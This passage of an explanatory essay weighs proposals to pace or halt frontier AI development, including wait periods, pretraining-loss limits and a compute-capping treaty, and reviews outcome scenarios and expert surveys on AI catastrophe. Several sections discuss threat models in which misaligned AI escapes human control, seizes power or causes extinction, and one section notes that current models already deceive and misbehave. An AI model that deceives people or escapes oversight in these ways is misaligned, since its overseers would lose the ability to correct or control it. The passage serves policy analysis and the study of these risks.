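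This reasoning counts only people who are alive now, and their interests differ. An 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year would need a year's delay to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points to gain from waiting. For a 20-year-old with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, a reduction of 0.1 points would be enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom also concentrates on existing people, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

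If future generations count, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify delay. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and lives of 80 years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.00006 percentage points. People who think it is no loss when someone never comes to exist will reject this figure and stay much closer to 0.75 percentage points.

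Both calculations leave out outcomes other than death. Delay could make permanent tyranny more likely if it gave a dictator time to catch up, or less likely if it gave parliaments time to agree on safeguards. Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that ASI might have prevented, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. A delay should therefore be judged by how much it reduces total risk, after subtracting any risk it adds.

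### Proposals to slow down

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. Amodei's September essay argues for pacing partly because developers could now learn more from studying their models. Calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in informative ways, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

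The essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has committed to this. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

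*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland's group modelled how much time these measures would gain. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's researchers would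 keep improving their methods in the meantime and could use them when training starts. These medians are uncertain and come from one group's model, but they indicate that pausing one activity gains much less time than the pause lasts.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations separated today's AI from a dangerous one, the waits would add 84 days. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The wait does have some value, since companies and regulators would learn how to apply and check such a rule before they needed a longer wait.

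Pachocki proposes limiting pretraining loss instead. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but see several ways around it. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but could miss subtler ones. Further reinforcement learning might also turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers without any improvement in pretraining.

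A limit would also leave companies with unused progress, which researchers call an overhang. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every six months during an 18-month limit, a company could make an eightfold jump as soon as the limit ended. Thieves could steal the better algorithms in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that the benefits of extra time can still outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into algorithms.

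### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI want a much longer delay, potentially decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Current AI could stay in use, but the ban would rule out new training runs as large as DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

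To enforce this, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A secret project could therefore train small models, but a frontier model would require thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide.

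Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If they became three times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The treaty therefore also restricts research that leads towards ASI, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. This restriction is probably the treaty's weakest part, because a few researchers with an idea are much harder to spot than a data centre. Inspectors' power to question scientists about their work could also be used for repression.

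Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. The treaty is easiest to justify for someone who thinks alignment needs decades of work and failure would probably kill everyone. For someone who expects a year or two of research to be enough, as Amodei does, a decades-long halt would lead to many deaths and add little safety.

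### Would rivals catch up?

The most common objection to slowing down is that others will not. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

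A leader can delay its work by up to the length of its lead without losing its place. With a six-month lead, it could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. Either option would set its progress back by six months and use up the lead, assuming its rival continues at the same rate. Export controls that slow the rival would allow a longer delay, while theft of the leader's model could end the lead overnight.

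Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same facts as Amodei. The American lead is much shorter than the time he thinks alignment needs, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. The plan would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, so it makes most sense if the risk of losing control of AI is larger than the risk of coming second to China.

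Each side would also need proof that the other had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted model for customers. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous access to the chips until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitors into them.

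Talks between the United States and China in 2026 have not gone nearly so far. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds.

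Waiting for better relations could make an agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread to more places and that chip production may become less concentrated, which would leave more sites to inspect and more suppliers to monitor. Self-improvement would add to the difficulty, because a country that thought it was only months from superintelligence would give up much more by signing.

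## How likely are the different outcomes?

Whether a treaty or a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the good and bad outcomes are. Nobody has built an ASI, so researchers cannot estimate the odds from past cases. Instead, some have written scenarios of what could happen, and others have asked experts for probabilities.

### Four ways of sorting the outcomes

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, which differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer dominates. In "Plateau", AI stays useful but narrow. In "Big AI", a few companies sell highly capable agents and gain control of the market. Each scenario has two endings. "Plateau" ends either with people adapting comfortably or with criminals using a freely available model to launch a wave of cyberattacks.

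*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, first sorts outcomes by how far the technology gets. In AI-Fizzle it disappoints, as nuclear power did. In Futurama and AI-Dystopia it matters about as much as the industrial revolution. People use it mostly for good in Futurama, while in AI-Dystopia it serves surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI improves itself until it resembles an alien civilisation, which looks after people in Singularia and wipes them out in Paperclipalypse. People don't control the AI in either of these last two worlds, so the five worlds don't include a dictator with an obedient ASI.

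*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' beliefs into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever builds ASI first will be able to disarm everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that AI will progress similarly but people will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the balance of military power or ending civilisation. None of the three describes a world in which several rivals each control an ASI.

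Borretti does include such a world, because one of the questions in his map is how many ASIs there are. He also includes outcomes that the other sets mostly omit, such as an international ban, a pandemic that someone causes with an obedient AI's help, and an unaligned ASI that departs for another star and leaves people alone. He does not ask how fast the transition happens. His question about "takeoff severity" concerns how deadly an unaligned ASI would be.

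| Set | Control | Distribution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | One of nine background factors, in the form of alignment | Main question | Main question |
| Aaronson and Barak | Separates AI as a tool from AI that acts for itself | Matters only in AI-Dystopia | Implied by self-improvement |
| Amadori and colleagues | Separates dominance from extinction | One winner or none | Separates replacement from the other two |
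| Borretti | Appears as alignment | Asks how many ASIs exist | Omitted |

### Why detail makes a story convincing

A scenario describes a possible course of events but, unlike a forecast, doesn't estimate how likely it is. Aaronson and Barak decline to give probabilities, and the Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive". Its researchers started with the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether anyone finds a reliable alignment method. They discarded the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

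They also dropped futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy. They did not think the dropped futures were unlikely. This choice is reasonable for planning, but a reader who sees misuse follow open models in every story may conclude that it is nearly certain.

Extra detail has a similar effect. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations that year. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though its scenario included the break that the first group was asked about. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which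 made the break easier to imagine.

A long scenario can be improbable even if every step seems plausible. If a scenario has twelve developments, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 7 per cent chance. In the Plateau scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but it has actually sped up. That rules out the scenario as written, though AI could still plateau later.

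### What experts have estimated

On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters gave Futurama about 30 per cent, AI-Dystopia 26 per cent and Singularia 18 per cent in August 2025, leaving about 26 per cent for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined. Metaculus scores forecasters for accuracy, but it could not do so after Paperclipalypse because everyone would be dead. Aaronson and Barak, who proposed the five worlds, point out that people might disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

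*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers. The survey, held in October 2023, received responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 per cent of those invited. Of the respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, though many of them still saw a real chance of disaster.

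The newest comparable figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its answers from May and June 2026. The table gives the median answer of the researchers or experts.

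| Survey | Outcome | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Long-run effect is "extremely bad", for example extinction | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
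| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people asked about losing control gave a higher probability than a separate group asked the broader question that includes it. Because the groups were different, no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did in the experiment about Poland. The wording also affected how many people put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Between 41 and 51 per cent did so for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 38 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome.

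These questions measure different things. The 2023 survey combined extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected people to live comfortably under AI rule and one who expected everyone to die could both answer 20 per cent. LEAP counted deaths, so its measure would include a disaster from which humanity recovered but not a peaceful, permanent loss of power. Neither survey defined ASI as AI that outperforms large human organisations. Even LEAP's rapid scenario only requires AI that matches or surpasses the best individuals.

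Estimates depend just as much on what counts as a catastrophe. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the LEAP figures.

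The LEAP forecast closest to power concentration is about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of them become authoritarian by 2040. This would be a disaster for their citizens, but it would not give anyone control of the world.

Some individuals are much more worried. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, that covers only the next ten years. According to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Both know the technology well, but newspapers report alarming estimates more readily than reassuring ones, so such statements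 are weak evidence of what experts typically think.

Surveys of what researchers want are also a poor guide to what they expect. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or 50 per cent.

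### How far to trust the forecasters

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). That is about 6 per cent a year if spread evenly over 15 years. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one that year, and AI had done so by November.

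Forecasts tend to underestimate AI progress. One surprise would prove little, since events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen, but the errors tend to go in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

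If the experts still underestimate progress, LEAP's rapid scenario deserves more weight than they give it. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, raising the probability of rapid progress from 20 to 50 per cent would raise the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 3.6 to 6 per cent.

The gap between 2 and 10 per cent does not show how much danger governments could remove by slowing AI down. As Alexander explains, a conditional forecast shows correlation, not causation. Rapid progress might be more likely in a world where the great powers are already racing and cutting safety precautions, and slowing AI down would not by itself end their rivalry.

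### Why the estimates cannot be added

Most published probabilities apply only if something else happens first. The following tree uses invented figures to show why this matters. Each row is one branch, and its overall chance is the product of the chances along it.

*Illustrative probability tree (invented figures, not a forecast)*

| ASI this century? | Do people keep control? | What follows? | Overall chance |
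|---|---|---|---|
| No (40%) | – | The world continues without ASI | 40% |
| Yes (60%) | Yes (70%) | Many people share its benefits (75%) | 31.5% |
| Yes (60%) | Yes (70%) | A small group takes power (25%) | 10.5% |
| Yes (60%) | No (30%) | People survive without power (75%) | 13.5% |
| Yes (60%) | No (30%) | Extinction (25%) | 4.5% |

On these figures, the risk of extinction is 25 per cent if people lose control, 7.5 per cent if ASI arrives, and 4.5 per cent overall. Three newspapers could each print one of these numbers and appear to report three different opinions. Adding the 25 per cent for extinction to the 25 per cent for a small group taking power would wrongly suggest a 50 per cent chance of one or the other, when the overall chance is 15 per cent.

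It is easy to make the same mistake with real estimates. The 23 per cent estimate for extreme power concentration applies only if AI does what the people controlling it intend, and Greenblatt's 25 per cent estimate for extinction applies only if misaligned AI systems have already seized power. To combine the two, a forecaster would have to multiply each by the chance that its condition holds, and people disagree most about those chances.

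### Does alignment settle everything?

On what critics call the all-or-nothing view, the outcome depends only on whether alignment succeeds. If it fails, people lose everything, and if it succeeds, a superintelligence solves their remaining problems. The second claim is more plausible than it may sound, because an ASI that shared most people's values would refuse to help with a coup and could design treaties and tax systems better than any ministry.

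MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems, such as new weapons and coups, could arrive before an aligned ASI does, though they agree that people can leave many later problems to it. Their objection is stronger if "aligned" only means obedient to an operator. If researchers made human control certain in the illustrative tree, the 18 per cent chance of losing control would disappear, but the chance of a small group taking power would rise from 10.5 to 15 per cent, because more futures would contain an ASI that someone could command.

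The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power that ASI would provide, whether or not any system escapes control. A perfectly obedient system could still show its owner how to make a weapon that nobody can stop. He also argues that people who find a rogue ASI implausible often mistakenly dismiss the whole risk, and that alignment research can speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

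An unaligned ASI might leave people alone, as on Borretti's map, or spare them because it cares about them slightly, so the first half of the view is also too simple. Alignment probably affects more of the outcomes than any other factor, but both good and terrible futures remain possible whether or not the ASI is aligned.

### Why informed people disagree

Experts could disagree because they know different facts, expect different things or care about different things. To find out which, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each opinion down into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.

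The models then paired optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never met, and looked for premises that could not both be true. Koçak and colleagues separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two sides settled a different disagreement. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent concerned forecasts and 11 per cent concerned values. Only 19 per cent concerned current facts, although facts made up 39 per cent of the premises.

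The disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and thinks that people's own AI assistants will block hostile ones much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without error. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether safety measures can keep pace with AI, whether many good AIs can contain a bad one, and whether people would get a second chance. These questions correspond closely to speed, distribution and control.

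One host chose these guests, so they do not represent experts in general. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Values may also matter less here than in other debates because nearly everyone opposes extinction. In the podcast's debates about AI companions, a third of disagreements were about values. A debate about handing power to a kind superintelligence would probably be more like those.

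The Forecasting Research Institute used a very different method and got a similar result. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. They counted extinction or a collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, but not a future in which people lose power and still live comfortably. Long discussions hardly changed either group's estimate.

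The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity, including harm short of extinction, and the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even one of the best they found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups. Many experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that this individual uncertainty accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other half.

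### Do the builders have an interest in the answer?

Companies that say they are close to superintelligence attract investors and make their products look powerful. Talk of future catastrophe can also distract from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this criticism. It also criticises how the survey of AI researchers framed its questions, and links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has put growing effort into AI's existential risks.

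A claim deserves less weight when the person making it stands to gain from it, but it may still be true. Suppose an investor sees a 10 per cent chance that ASI is near, and a company then announces that it is. If the company would have announced this whether or not it was true, the investor should stay at 10 per cent. If the company is three times as likely to announce it when it is true as when it is false, the investor should raise the estimate to 25 per cent.

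AI companies gain most if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful and reasonably safe, so their incentives give more reason to doubt their timetables and promised benefits than their warnings. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence, which is consistent with the leaders exaggerating. But the LEAP panel has since proved too cautious about several capabilities, so its errors probably explain part of the gap.

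Some insiders have also spoken against their employers' commercial interest. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. It does not call for an immediate slowdown, so signing committed their companies to little. Surveys can reduce the pressure on individuals by hiding names, as the organisers of the 272-expert study did, according to the University of Queensland (2026). But anonymity cannot correct for the fact that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to work on it.

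Talk of superintelligence could also change how likely each outcome is. If a government believes that superintelligence is close and that only one company can build it safely, it may give that company money, secrecy and protection from competitors. This would make power concentration more likely even if the company had exaggerated how close superintelligence was.
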